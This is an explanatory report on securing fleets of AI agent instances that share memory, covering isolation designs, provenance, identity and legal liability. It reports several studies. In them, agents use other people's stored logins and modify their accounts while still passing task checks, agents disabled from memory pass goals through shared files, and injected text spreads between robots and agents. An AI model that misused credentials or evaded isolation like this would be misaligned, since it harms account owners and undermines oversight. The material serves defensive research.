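An instance that saves a password in shared memory can give other instances the access that comes with it. Suppose an instance working for engineering saves the department's login for a supplier's website. An instance working for finance could find it and order on engineering's account. The website would accept the login, and the order would count against engineering's budget. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential does not establish which actions its holder may take, and advises companies to verify on whose behalf an agent is acting.

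In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents retrieve other users' logins from shared memory. Their simulated environment had 99 users with accounts on versions of services such as Amazon and Gmail, and they put 763 of these users' past logins into one store. When an agent retrieved the five notes most relevant to its task, those notes included another user's login for 84.7 percent of the apps it needed. The rate varied from 28.9 to 99.6 percent across 54 ways of setting up the store, and only dividing it by user brought the rate to zero.

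The agents rarely used those logins. DeepSeek Flash used them in none of 60 runs when the notes described past sessions, and in 3 of 60 when the notes appeared as facts about the current user. A graph of this store would therefore have shown far more possible misuse than occurred.

In a harder follow-up test, So and colleagues replaced the user's own login for one app with another person's, leaving only one candidate in memory, and varied how the note described that login. When the login was unlabelled, seven models used it in 80 to 94 percent of runs and changed the other person's account in up to 43 percent. The table shows two of the models.

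| How memory presented the other person's login | DeepSeek Flash (runs of 35 that used it) | Claude Sonnet 5 (runs of 35 that used it) |
|---|---|---|
| Record with no owner | 31 | 31 |
| Record with the owner's name at the end | 23 | 28 |
| Note about an earlier session, no owner | 9 | 20 |
| Same note, naming the owner | 0 | 1 |
| Same note, wrongly naming the current user | 13 | 19 |

Across all paired runs in which only the name differed, naming the owner reduced misuse from 92 of 305 runs to 1. Adding an instruction to use only the current user's logins was less effective, lowering DeepSeek's misuse of unlabelled records from 31 runs to 13 and Sonnet's from 31 to 25. Restoring the user's own login alongside the other person's also nearly eliminated misuse.

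So and colleagues designed the test to provoke mistakes in one simulated environment, so its rates do not apply to ordinary offices. The last row of the results is the most useful for setting permissions. A name in a note helps only if it is correct, so the software should take it from the authenticated session rather than let the model fill it in. A model may ignore even a correct name, so a stronger check would compare the owner of the login with the person the task is for and refuse access if they differ. This would tie permission to the person behind the task, which neither a limit on each instance nor a limit on the whole fleet would do.

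A company that checks only whether the job got done may never notice that an agent used another person's account. In 29 runs by three of the models, the agent did this and still passed the environment's official test. In one of those runs, it bought the right earbuds with the other person's saved card.

### Can one instance approve another's order?

Banks often require two people to release a large payment, so that one person's error or dishonesty is not enough to send it. The purchasing company might want the same protection for orders over $500 without making a person read each one. Meta's rule allows reliable validation other than human approval, and Meta plans research on "oversight agents" that could provide it. For now, Meta prefers conventional software safeguards and human approval.

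A second instance of the same model adds less protection than a second person might, because correlated errors let more faulty orders past both checkers, as the earlier calculation showed. The conditions for commodity traders suggest that a better approver would run on a separately developed model, follow different instructions and have no access to the shared store. The traders' ban on knowing each other's decisions can't apply unchanged, because the approver has to see the order. But it doesn't have to see the ordering instance's reasons if it checks the order against the company's records.

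The power to approve should also count as C in the graph, because an approval causes something to happen. An approver that reads suppliers' text and private contracts therefore has all three properties, so its approval can't make up for the ordering instance having all three as well. The company can avoid this by giving the approver predefined fields instead of a written justification.

Access to the same store would also cause problems with logins. If a note wrongly says that engineering's login belongs to finance, an approver that consults the note will find nothing wrong. In an earlier round of the test by So and colleagues, agents that had logged in with another person's details rarely checked whose account they were in. DeepSeek looked at the profile in 12 of 98 such runs and Sonnet in 5 of 116.

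The fleet also needs a rule for refusals. Suppose each instance wrongly approves a bad order 10 percent of the time, and an ordering instance can ask any of the other 39. If it keeps asking after each refusal and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one approves is

*1 − 0.9³⁹ ≈ 0.98*

Independent judgement makes a second check valuable, but it also makes a repeated request more likely to succeed. A refusal should therefore apply to every instance in the fleet, and the ordering system should detect when another instance resubmits a refused order or splits it into smaller orders.

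Human approvers can also miss combinations, because each request may show only part of an operation. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that requests may move between reviewers who each assume someone else will catch a problem, and that systems may approve requests automatically when nobody answers in time. These warnings come from a list of threats drawn up with the help of AI, so they aren't evidence of how often such failures happen.

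How much an instance may approve should depend on what it can verify. A separate model with access to the contract and the stock count can check nearly everything that matters about a $700 repeat order at a contract price. But nothing in the company's records can confirm an emailed request to send a supplier's payments to a new bank account, so a person should call the supplier on a number the company already had.

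## How can instances be isolated, and at what cost?

An instance can check another's order independently only if the other instance can't influence it through the memory store, a shared folder or some other path. A company can close some or all of these paths, but most also carry information that the instances need. To compare its options, the company needs a definition of isolation that it can test.

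### Noninterference

Computer scientists faced a similar problem when people with different security clearances began to share computers. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed a definition in 1982, in *Security Policies and Security Models*. One group of users is *noninterfering* with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second group can see. For a fleet, let *w* be the whole sequence of actions by all the instances, and let *w∖A* be the same sequence without the actions of instance A. Instance A does not interfere with instance B if B's output is the same either way, for every possible *w*:

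*out(B, w) = out(B, w∖A)*

The definition of noninterference doesn't list channels, so it also covers those that nobody thought of, such as the work plans in the Barcelona repository. It applies in one direction at a time. An instance that can read the store but can't affect any other instance doesn't interfere with the instances that write to the store, although they interfere with it. Noninterference doesn't make instances dissimilar. Two copies of a model can make the same mistake because they have the same weights, even if neither affects the other.

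The purchasing company's ordering instances have to learn delivery days from somewhere, so the company can allow a few narrow exceptions to noninterference rather than enforce it completely. The weekday field suggested earlier passes on at most log₂ 7, or about 2.8, bits of information each time, whereas a free-text note has no such limit.

### The removal test

With an ordinary program, a company could delete A's actions, run B again and see whether the output changed. A language model can give different outputs for identical inputs, so a single changed output proves nothing. Turning off the random choice of words doesn't fully solve this, because, as *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* notes, the way a provider batches requests can also vary. The company therefore has to compare many runs:

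1. Copy the store as it was when B began, then make a second copy without A's notes or anything derived from them.
2. Run B's task many times with each copy, using the same recorded emails and a simulated ordering system.
3. Compare how often a result that matters occurs, such as an order for express delivery.
4. Run another batch with the full copy, to see how much two batches differ when nothing has changed.

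For a result *E*, the amount of interference is

*I(E) = P(E | full store) − P(E | store without A's notes)*

The contamination study by Yang and colleagues made this kind of comparison for one earlier conversation. The number of runs a company needs depends on the size of the effect. If A's notes raise the rate of express orders from 20 to 70 percent, the company needs about 12 runs with each copy for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If they raise it only to 25 percent, it needs about 1,100 with each copy.

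A bad result that never occurs may still be possible. After *n* runs without one, the highest rate that remains plausible at 95 percent confidence is

*1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

This is 45 percent after 5 runs and 1 percent after 300.

Removing one instance's notes at a time can miss interference. Suppose two instances have each saved a note in favour of express service. If the company removes either note, the ordering instance still reads the other and behaves as before, so neither instance seems to have influenced it. The company should therefore also run the test with all the other 39 instances' notes removed at once.

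Removing an instance's notes from shared memory requires a record of which instance wrote them. In Anthropic's memory stores, every change creates a new version that records which session made it, and a developer can use these versions to rebuild a store without that session's notes. The service may delete old versions after 30 days, though it always keeps the recent versions of notes still in the store. The developer also has to find any notes that other sessions based on the removed ones, because the version history records only which session made each change.

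### Five designs

| Design | Blocks | What still passes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate machines and stores | Notes, files and messages | Effects through the outside world | Whatever the instances could have learned from one another |
| Shared read-only memory | Influence among the instances that read it | Mistakes in the shared text | Someone has to keep the text current |
| A scope checked on every read | Notes meant for other readers | False or misapplied notes that the reader may see | Checks on every path, and some useful notes withheld |
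| Labels that follow information | Uses that the original sources don't permit | Errors in the labels, and approved exceptions | Restrictions that build up as instances combine sources |
| Shared writes held for review | Notes that the reviewer recognises as bad | Plausible mistakes | Delay and reviewers' time |

### Separate machines and stores

The strictest design gives every instance its own machine, files, accounts and memory. The instances still act on the same world, so if one buys a supplier's last bearings, another will find them sold out. They may also share weights, which need their own safeguards.

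A company that has closed only one path between its instances can easily think it has separated them. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers disabled agents' memory tool, and some agents passed their goals to later agents through shared files instead. Agents can also share information through messages, and in privacy tests by Gupta and colleagues, agents without memory sent each other far more messages than agents with memory.

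*When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) tested a partial separation in a simulated kitchen with two robots, Alice and Bob. Normally, one language model call processes both robots' observations and chooses both robots' actions. The researchers put misleading text into Alice's observations only. Bob acted on that text in 3 of 5 runs with the shared call and in none of 5 when each robot had its own call.

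A split of 3 to 0 between two groups of five would occur by chance about one time in six. In an earlier round, Bob had acted on the text in all 5 runs with the shared call. That strengthens the case for separation but also shows how much results vary between batches. Even with separate calls, the robots shared a planner and a memory, and a different text later reached Bob through that memory and changed its actions in 1 of 5 runs. Separate calls also use the model more and reduce coordination. The robots finished their kitchen task in 2 of 5 runs instead of 3, but that difference is far too small to interpret.

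Strict separation substantially lowers performance when instances do related work. In the earlier study by Wang and colleagues, shared memory raised the pass rate on computer tasks by about 8 points over private memory. Removing memory altogether lowers performance further. On a privacy benchmark in *HEAMS* (2026), an agent without memory leaked private details in about 3 percent of tasks, but a judge rated only about a third of its answers as good.

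### Read-only memory

Developers can give a session read-only access to one of Anthropic's memory stores instead of the default read-and-write access. The file system then rejects any attempt to write, whatever the instance's instructions. Anthropic suggests having many sessions share one read-only store of reference material and giving each session its own writable store for notes. Sessions set up this way can't influence one another through memory.

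When instances can't write to the shared store, new information reaches them more slowly. If a supplier moves its deliveries from Thursday to Friday, the instance that reads the announcement can't pass it on, so the company's other 39 instances don't learn of the change until a person or a program updates the store. The delay matters little for accounting rules that change once a year, but a lot for stock levels.

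Access is set per session, so some instances can write to a store that others can only read. The purchasing company could give write access to the instances that read private records and read-only access to the ordering instances. The ordering instances would still receive budgets, but they could no longer mislead the rest of the fleet by saving a mistaken note.

### A scope on every read

A company can instead keep one writable store and check every time whether the reader may see each note. Lin and colleagues state the requirement formally. Whatever reader *π* searches for with query *q*, the retrieval step *R* may return only notes whose scope includes that reader:

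*R(q, π, M) ⊆ {m ∈ M : π ∈ scope(m)}*

They also report how to prevent the kind of disclosure described earlier, in which a search of a pooled store returns another user's entries. In *MemLeak*, a 2026 study by Mudgal and colleagues, each of three measures could block it:

- divide the store, so that a search covers only the current user's part
- filter the search by the owner recorded on each entry
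- check who owns the results after the search, before the model reads them

The last check can catch a fault in the search itself, but only if the recorded owner is correct.

All three measures act before the notes reach the model. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) argues for checking permission at this stage and applying the same decision in every store an agent can read. Checking the model's answer is less reliable because the fact is already in the model's context and the answer may reveal it. In *GateMem* (2026), a benchmark for memory that several people share, some systems withheld a protected medical record but confirmed what type of record it was. The benchmark also found cases in which a system refused someone who had permission.

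*Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (2026) describes software that runs beneath the agents and restricts which of them can read each memory. When every memory was private, no agent retrieved another's memories in any of 450 trials, so the true rate of such leaks is probably below 0.7 percent. The software controls only who can read a memory, so an agent can still save false information for others to read. If the software misidentifies a user, it will also apply the rules correctly to the wrong person's memories.

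Someone also has to set each scope. Wang and colleagues based their privacy tests on a survey in which people disagreed about which kinds of facts are private, so a company can't set scopes by category alone. In *HEAMS*, a language model reviewed each retrieved memory and withheld sensitive details unless the task clearly needed them. This reduced leaks, but the agent also left out more of the details it was allowed to share.

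### A commercial service under test

Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested whether MemClaw, a commercial memory service, enforces its scopes. MemClaw lets a customer run several fleets of agents and set each memory's scope to one agent, one fleet or the whole customer account. Three of the five authors work for Caura.ai, which makes MemClaw, and the same group built the testing software. The study is therefore not an independent audit, though they publish results that reflect badly on the product.

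The main test of scope used four fleets of six agents. One agent in each fleet saved two secrets, one for its fleet and one for itself alone. All 24 agents then tried to obtain all eight secrets. Under the scopes, 28 of the 192 attempts should have succeeded. Searches restricted to the agent's own fleet still returned the secret in 72 of the other 164 attempts, and missed it in 4 of the 28.

An agent that knows a memory's identifier can also fetch it without a search. For these fetches, the service identified the agent but checked only its customer account. In a small test, an agent with permission to read only its own fleet's memories fetched one from another fleet. The company fixed the fault the next day. In a retest, all 36 such attempts failed, and all 36 attempts by agents with wider permission succeeded.

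The paper reports no such fix for search. But in a separate experiment, 80 searches by agents outside the fleet returned none of the fleet's memories. Both results come from one customer account, and the study didn't test whether one customer could read another's memories.

Provenance gave the best results. The researchers created 50 chains of four memories: an observation, a hypothesis, a response, and a check that the response had worked. Every memory after the first named the one before it. Starting from the last memory, the testing software traced all 50 chains back to their origin and found the correct author at each step, in about 1.2 seconds per chain. The software had to save memories more slowly than the service's limit of ten per second, because earlier runs had lost parts of chains when the service rejected writes.

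This shows that MemClaw preserves the links it receives. The testing software supplied every link correctly, but an instance in a real fleet might fail to record which email its note came from, or record the wrong one.

The last problem is that MemClaw can discard corrections. It has a detector that marks an old fact as outdated when a new one contradicts it, but a separate filter first rejects notes that look like duplicates. "Supplier delivers on Thursdays" and "Supplier delivers on Fridays" are nearly identical as text, so the filter can reject the correction and leave the old day in place.

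Margalit and colleagues tested 200 pairs of contradictory notes, and the filter rejected 206 of the 400 notes, partly because the test notes used repetitive wording. The detector handled the contradiction correctly in all 90 pairs where both notes passed the filter. They suggest running the detector first, or making the filter less strict for notes that state facts in a structured form.

These checks also slow down saving notes. In the contradiction test, the median save took 1.8 seconds, but the slowest 1 percent took more than 19 seconds. Once the service had saved a note, other agents could find it almost immediately.

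### Labels that follow information

A scope protects a single note, but instances combine notes. Suppose an instance writes a summary from two sources: the highest price the company would pay, which is private, and an email from a supplier, which is untrusted. Systems for *information flow control* give the summary *c* a label based on the labels of its sources *a* and *b*:

*readers(c) = readers(a) ∩ readers(b)*

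*trust(c) = min(trust(a), trust(b))*

Only people allowed to see both sources may see the summary, and it is no more trustworthy than the less trustworthy source. The software would therefore stop an instance from emailing the summary to the supplier or using it to justify a payment.

Two research systems from 2025 apply this idea to language-model agents, and neither depends on the model to detect a problem. CaMeL, as Margalit and colleagues describe it, attaches a record of origin and permitted uses to each value and enforces the rules when the agent calls a tool. Fides labels information for confidentiality and integrity, and its planner enforces the labels by fixed rules.

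Lin and colleagues caution that protections of this kind mostly work within one session. For a fleet, the memory store would have to save each note's labels and restore them when another instance reads the note. Otherwise, that instance would receive the private price as ordinary text. A wrong label also affects everything that depends on it. For example, if a trusted tool repeats an outside claim, the software may treat the claim as the company's own.

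Labels become more restrictive as an instance reads more. An instance that has opened one private contract may be unable to write to any supplier for the rest of its session, even about something unrelated. The company then needs approved exceptions, such as the weekday field, and information can leak through them.

An experiment on deletion shows how quickly such dependencies accumulate. Lin and colleagues describe LinEra, a system that treats everything visible to the model when it writes a memory as a source of that memory. If someone deletes a source, everything derived from it becomes unreadable. The researchers deleted 1 percent of the turns in ten long conversations:

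| What the model saw when writing each memory | Derived memories lost | Score on later questions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| A whole session | 73.0% | 27.8 → 13.8 |
| Four turns | 3.8% | 31.8 → 30.7 |

The second result is close to the expected 3.9 percent (1 − 0.99⁴). A company that wants precise labels should therefore have instances write short notes from one source at a time. A note that takes the delivery day from a single email depends only on that email, but a summary of the day's correspondence depends on all of it.

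### Review before release

The loosest of the five designs lets every instance propose notes for everyone but holds them until a person or program approves them. Anthropic's stores share a new note immediately, but a developer can add a review stage by making the common store read-only, having each session write to its own store, and copying approved notes across through the API. "Dreaming" already allows a similar review. It puts the reorganised memories in a new store and leaves the original unchanged, so the developer can compare the two before switching sessions to the new one.

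Review tools need access rules too. *memorywire* (2026) describes a screen where an operator can approve, reject or merge an agent's memories. The software checks that each memory belongs to the agent whose page the operator has open, so nobody can change another agent's memory by guessing its identifier. But all operators share one login credential, so the software can't yet limit which agents each operator may review.

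*Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* measured how well automatic checks stop errors as work passes between agents. Each task went through a planner, an executor, a specialist and a validator in turn, all running on GPT-4o-mini with separate contexts. The researcher introduced false or unwanted content only at the planner and ran the sequence 100 times with each of three arrangements.

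Without checks, the content appeared in the planner's output in 40 runs, the executor's in 47, the specialist's in 72 and the validator's in 75. When the work was compared with trusted reference answers at every handover, the content appeared in none of the 100 final outputs. With checks for unusual behaviour instead, it appeared in 4. With each type of check, at least one agent along the way still showed contamination in 60 runs.

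The reference answers came from before the contamination, so the perfect score is a best case. A purchasing reviewer has no reference answer when a supplier announces a new delivery day. In a more realistic test across eight models, a fresh call to a model checked each answer without a reference, which reduced contamination by 20 to 79 percent, with a median of 36.5 percent. Checking in the same context was less dependable. When Claude Sonnet 4 reviewed its own answers that way, contamination rose from 70 to 80 percent. These models are now old, but the comparison supports keeping the reviewer's context separate from the author's.

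If a person spends two minutes reviewing each of the fleet's 80 daily notes, review takes 2 hours and 40 minutes a day, and an urgent correction has to wait in the queue. If the reviewer approves a bad note, a developer can restore the earlier text from the version history, but this doesn't cancel the orders that other instances placed in the meantime.

### How much isolation is enough?

A company can reasonably monitor an instance on its own if removing everything the rest of the fleet wrote barely changes the results that matter. The acceptable change depends on the harm. For an unnecessary express delivery, a difference of 1 percentage point may be fine, and a few hundred runs can rule out anything much larger if the mistake never occurs. For a payment to a fraudster's bank account, the company might tolerate a rate of 1 in 10,000. Showing that would take about 30,000 runs without a failure,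 so it makes more sense to block what the rest of the fleet wrote from affecting these payments than to test whether it does.

A passed test also covers only the tasks, weights and instructions the company tested. A new shared folder or a model update could bring the influence back, so the company has to repeat the test after such changes.

One-way sharing needs less joint monitoring than a store that every instance can write to. If the ordering instances can only read the store and have no other way to reach the instances that read private records, a reviewer can examine a records reader without looking at what the ordering instances did. A reviewer who examines an ordering instance still needs the history of every note it opened. In the purchasing fleet as first described, all 40 instances can read and write everything, so a note from any of them could explain what any other did.

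## Who is accountable when a fleet causes harm?

Suppose the purchasing fleet's ordering instances also pay invoices. The company buys bearings from a supplier called Hallam, which writes in March that another firm, Corby, will deliver the next order on its behalf. An instance that reads email misunderstands this and saves a note that Corby has taken over Hallam's business. An instance that reads private records repeats the claim in a list of payments due: "March bearings, $450, pay Corby." An ordering instance pays Corby, and two weeks later Hallam asks for its money.

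The explanation has to cover all three instances, because the note, the list entry and the payment were each necessary for Corby to receive the money. But some of these steps were more avoidable than others. The email reader misread an email that contained the right information. The records reader could have opened the contract, which names Hallam as the party to pay. The ordering instance saw an ordinary entry below the $500 limit. To establish this, a reviewer needs the original email, the history of the note, and a log of what each session read before it acted.

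None of the three instances can compensate Hallam, because they own nothing. They also have no jobs to lose, and their sessions may be over. Reid and colleagues note that dismissal and liability don't deter agents, and they recommend assigning responsibility for agents in advance to people in roles such as system owner or approver. If the head of purchasing answers for every payment the fleet makes, Hallam has someone to call on the first day, before the reviewer has worked out what went wrong.

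### Four levels of identity

The reviewer can trace the payment only if the records distinguish between the instances. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes four levels at which an AI system can have an identifier.

| Level | What the identifier picks out | Typical form | In the Hallam case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained weights | A digital fingerprint of the weights | The same for all 40 instances |
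| Agent configuration | A model with particular instructions and tools | A fingerprint of the instructions | Separates email readers, records readers and ordering instances |
| Running instance | One process on one machine | A short-lived digital certificate | Shows which ordering instance paid Corby |
| Delegated authority | What a person or organisation has allowed | A signed token | Shows on whose behalf it paid |

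An agent can be identified by its model, its configuration or its running instance, but each level leaves something out. A model card, the document in which a developer describes a model, can't prove that the model now running is the one it describes. A configuration can change while the model stays the same, and Otsuka and colleagues place most identity-related weaknesses at this level, because attackers can steal an agent's credentials or slip instructions into its context. A certificate for a running instance proves that a trusted process is acting, but not what it will do next.

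A token that delegates authority should permit less at each handover, so that no subagent can do more than the original person authorized. The common standard for such tokens, OAuth 2.0, works well for one handover but provides no way to verify a chain of several.

In the Hallam case, even a perfect chain of tokens would not reveal the source of the error. The ordering instance's token leads back to the head of purchasing, who authorised it to pay invoices. The false claim came from the email reader, which had no authority over payments and only passed on a note. Because tokens trace only authority, the company also needs a record of where the note came from.

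It also needs identifiers for individual instances. Reid and colleagues argue that an identifier for the model or the type of agent is too coarse to distinguish the actions of otherwise identical instances. If the log records only "email agent", a reviewer can't tell whether one session misread one message or ten sessions made the same mistake. Ten bad sessions would suggest a fault in the instructions or the weights, while a single one would suggest an unlucky misreading. The identifiers must also stay in the records after the instances have gone, because complaints can arrive later, as Hallam's did after two weeks.

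Each identifier then has to lead to a person. Reid and colleagues describe three ways this link can break. Several people may share the account an agent uses, an agent may serve several people without recording whose task it is doing, or the company may never have connected its agents to their owners. They consider all three problems fixable with existing technology, but only 21.9 percent of organisations treat agents as separate identities, and 45.6 percent run them on shared access keys, according to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite.

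Identifiers can also help stop a bad payment. Security engineers use the term *confused deputy* for a program that uses its permission at the request of another program that lacks it. The records reader couldn't pay anyone, but its list entry led an ordering instance to pay Corby. Reid and colleagues say that an agent should never treat another agent's output as proof of authorisation, and recommend checking authority again at each sensitive action. The payment software could have looked up who approved Corby as a payee and found that nobody had.

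### When other organisations have agents too

The company can investigate the Hallam payment because it controls every instance involved. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

| Tier | Who sets the rules | Basis for trust | If a false claim leads to a payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs every agent | Known origin | The company can read every log and stop every instance |
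| Federated governance | Several organisations accept common rules, or a mediator sets them | The shared framework | The company needs the other side's records, and the rules decide whether it gets them |
| Open environment | Nobody governs the whole | Verification, or none | The company may be unable to find out who ran the other agent |

Suppose Hallam also used an agent, which wrongly told the fleet to pay Corby. The company's log would show the message but not why Hallam's agent sent it. The company also couldn't take back the money on its own once it had left the account. The two companies could make a standing agreement on which logs they must exchange and who bears the loss. Part of this arrangement already exists at Walmart, where Pactum's agents negotiate with suppliers within limits that Walmart sets, although people still negotiate for the suppliers.

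The boundary between tiers can also fall within a single company, because Reid and colleagues count a division or even a team as an organisation if it governs its own agents. If engineering and finance each wrote the rules for their own purchasing instances, the shared store would connect two separately governed groups. The departments would need to agree on who is accountable for a note that one writes and the other uses.

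### The work at NIST

A standard way to identify agents would make it easier to write rules shared between companies. NIST plans a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could work for agents. The agency's February 2026 concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the conference session description *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, from Identiverse.

NIST has since taken a position on one of its own questions, arguing in a blog post that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates them. This would rule out running 40 instances on one employee's login. A second post in the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on October 27.

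The project was still at an early stage in mid-November. Its web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, on the site of NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), listed its status as soliciting comments. (The page now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", in place of "AI".) The centre had published a summary of the responses and opened an online collection of resources, but had not yet published a draft description of the project.

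Otsuka and colleagues reviewed the existing standards and found none that covers an agent's identity from creation to retirement. The standards are most mature for proving which process is running and least mature for verifying a long chain of delegation. Reid and colleagues are more optimistic and hold that the technology already exists, but the two views mostly concern different situations. A company can identify the instances in its own fleet with current tools, but it has no standard way to follow a task through the agents of several other companies.

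### Is a responsible person enough?

Arbel and colleagues quote the law professor Jack Balkin, who argues that the key question is how to divide rights and duties "among *human beings*" when AI systems cause benefits or injuries. On this view, the law needs only thin identity, which links an action to a responsible person or firm. Arbel and colleagues compare thin identity to the rules that require banks to identify their customers.

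Thin identity is enough to get Hallam paid, because Hallam knows which company owes it money. Thin identity is harder to establish when agents from many sources work together. Arbel and colleagues imagine a person who asks an AI assistant to improve a slow internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and calls in several cheap open models. Months later, investigators find that one of these agents had used a defence contractor's network without permission. The cheap agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the connection. Users and developers who fear liability have a reason to keep their agents hard to trace, so Arbel and colleagues expect the law will have to require identification.

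They also argue that thin identity will not be enough. The responsible person cannot foresee or watch every decision, and may be abroad, dead or unable to pay. If a Wal-Mart employee went on a killing spree, they say, it would be perverse for the law to punish only Wal-Mart, since the employee knew of the plan and could have prevented the harm by not carrying it out. They therefore want the law to penalise AI agents too, and to count them by their goals.

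A penalty would not have discouraged the mistake in the Hallam case, because the email reader gained nothing from it and didn't know it was making one. A check on new payees would have prevented the payment whatever the instance's goals were. The argument for penalties is stronger for agents that recognise a rule and break it anyway, as many of those on the OpenAI message board did, but a penalty would have worked on them only if they had something to lose.

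### The algorithmic corporation

To give them something to lose, Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the *algorithmic corporation* or *A-corp*, which people own and AI agents run. It would work as follows:

1. The owners register the corporation and disclose who they are. It receives a unique number and can hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued.
2. An AI manager receives a secret digital key. Whoever holds the key can act for the corporation.
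3. The manager issues limited tokens to other instances. One might let an instance read network settings, and another might let it spend up to $100. The manager can revoke them at any time.
4. Anyone dealing with the corporation checks the token against a public registry, which also lists its limits. A purchase above the limit fails, as a card payment does.
5. Every action with a valid token legally belongs to the corporation, which can't defend itself by saying that a subagent exceeded its role.

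If the purchasing fleet were an A-corp, Hallam could sue it without knowing whether it contained one agent or 40, and a court wouldn't need to know either. The signed tokens would link the payment to the manager's key, and the key to the owners.

Arbel and colleagues expect an A-corp to become a single agent, in the sense of having coherent goals, without anyone inspecting those goals. An agent needs money and computing power to achieve almost anything, and in this scheme it could hold them only through an A-corp. A manager would therefore share broad powers only with instances it trusted to have the same goals, and give the others narrow tokens. Suppose one instance wants to book its user a flight to Istanbul and another wants to book one to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul instance holds the key, it might let the other book only the car to the airport. Managers who trusted the wrong instances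 would lose the A-corp's money, and badly run A-corps would close, leaving those whose members worked towards compatible goals.

Some businesses would use A-corps voluntarily, because customers and lenders want to know whom they can sue. But a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never chose to deal with it, and some buyers would rather not know who is selling. Arbel and colleagues therefore don't think voluntary use would be enough. They would eventually require AI agents to act through registered corporations when taking significant actions in public, and require businesses to check the agents' credentials. This would be a smaller legal change than it sounds, because Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations that software can govern. Those organisations usually run on blockchains, which Arbel and colleagues consider unnecessary for A-corps.

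### Objections to the A-corp

One objection is that penalties work on people because people feel fear and loss, and AI agents may feel neither. Arbel and colleagues reply that an agent only has to act as if it had a goal and change course when one route becomes less rewarding. They have built an online simulation in which readers can change the legal payoffs and watch language models respond. The simulation shows that models can take a stated penalty into account, but not that they would protect a corporation's assets over months of work. Nobody has tried the full scheme.

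A dangerous agent might also use an A-corp to get the resources it needs, behaving well until it is strong enough to misbehave. Arbel and colleagues answer that such an agent would seek resources anyway, and that courts can see and seize what an A-corp owns. Other A-corps that profit from a stable legal order would also have a reason to resist such an agent. But the threat of seizure would not deter an agent that expects to defeat the authorities, which is the case critics fear most.

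A related concern is that successful A-corps would gradually own much of the economy. The proposed remedies are taxes, redistribution and limits set by voters. Arbel and colleagues point out that even without A-corps, the profits from automation will go to someone, perhaps a few AI companies.

Lynn LoPucki, a legal scholar, would ban companies run by algorithms because they would be mostly useful for crime. The registry answers part of this objection by tying every A-corp to named owners. It does less about the *limited liability* that Arbel and colleagues favour, under which owners normally lose no more than they have invested. Suppose a mistake by an A-corp would cost other people *H*, and the corporation has assets *A*. A precaution that lowers the probability of the mistake by *Δp* saves the corporation money only if its cost *c* satisfies

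*c < Δp × min(H, A)*

If *H* is $50,000 and a yearly check lowers the probability from 2 to 1 percent, the check prevents $500 of expected harm, so it is worth its $300 cost. But a corporation with $10,000 in assets can lose only that much, so the check saves it only $100. If it considered only its own finances, it would skip the check unless it had at least $30,000 at stake. Arbel and colleagues note that courts can already make owners pay when a company has too little capital, and the paper is open to stricter liability if experience shows a need for it. A minimum capital requirement would give the company a financial reason to run the check before anyone was harmed.

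Owners could also undermine the incentives. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner might take out all the corporation's assets as dividends if the agents' goals differed from the owner's. They think an owner might instead let the agents spend some of the money on their own goals, much like a salary. If owners generally preferred the dividends, the agents would have little reason to protect the corporation's funds.

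Keys and tokens show which corporation acted, but the proposal does not address false claims that come from outside that corporation through shared memory. Suppose Corby's business and the purchasing fleet were separate A-corps that used the same memory service, and one of Corby's instances had saved the false note. The registry would attribute the payment to the purchasing corporation alone. Hallam could still recover its money, but the penalty would fall on the corporation that acted on the note. To recover the loss from Corby, that corporation would have to prove who wrote the note, which would again require provenance.

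### What existing law already does

Courts can hold a company responsible for its software without an A-corp. In the Hallam case they would barely need to consider the software, because the company owes Hallam for the bearings and paying someone else usually doesn't cancel a debt. Hallam doesn't have to prove which instance made the mistake, or that anyone was careless. The company can then try to get the money back from Corby.

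Employer liability is the obvious model for harm outside a contract. In US law, as Arbel and colleagues outline it, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their jobs. It generally isn't liable when an employee pursues an independent course that serves none of the employer's purposes, unless it was itself careless in choosing or supervising that employee. The employee remains personally liable too.

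The analogy with employees is incomplete because an AI instance can't pay its share of any damages. The rule on supervision may apply best. It requires the company to take reasonable care over the arrangement as a whole. A company that let instances make payments based on unverified notes could break that rule even if every instance had followed its instructions.

When liability depends on what a company knew, it matters how the law combines what separate minds know. Suppose the company tells a government customer that it has paid all its suppliers. The instance that writes the statement has seen the payment list, and another has read Hallam's complaint. Neither has seen both. Did the company knowingly make a false statement?

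The *collective knowledge* doctrine suggests that a company can know something even if no single employee knows all of it. Its leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England*, which a US appeals court decided in 1987. Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. A customer repeatedly withdrew more than that by presenting several cheques at once, each for a smaller amount, and the bank filed no reports. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, another knew a second part and a third knew the rest, then the bank knew all of it. The appeals court upheld the bank's conviction on 31 counts. It reasoned that companies divide up knowledge by dividing up work, and should not escape a duty by doing so.

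Critics object that a company can be guilty of knowing something that nobody in it knew. They also read the case more narrowly, because the court found evidence that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duty. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), another appeals court rejected the doctrine as a way to prove that a contractor had knowingly made false claims to the government. The court objected to establishing guilty knowledge by combining pieces of innocent knowledge held by people who might never have been in contact.

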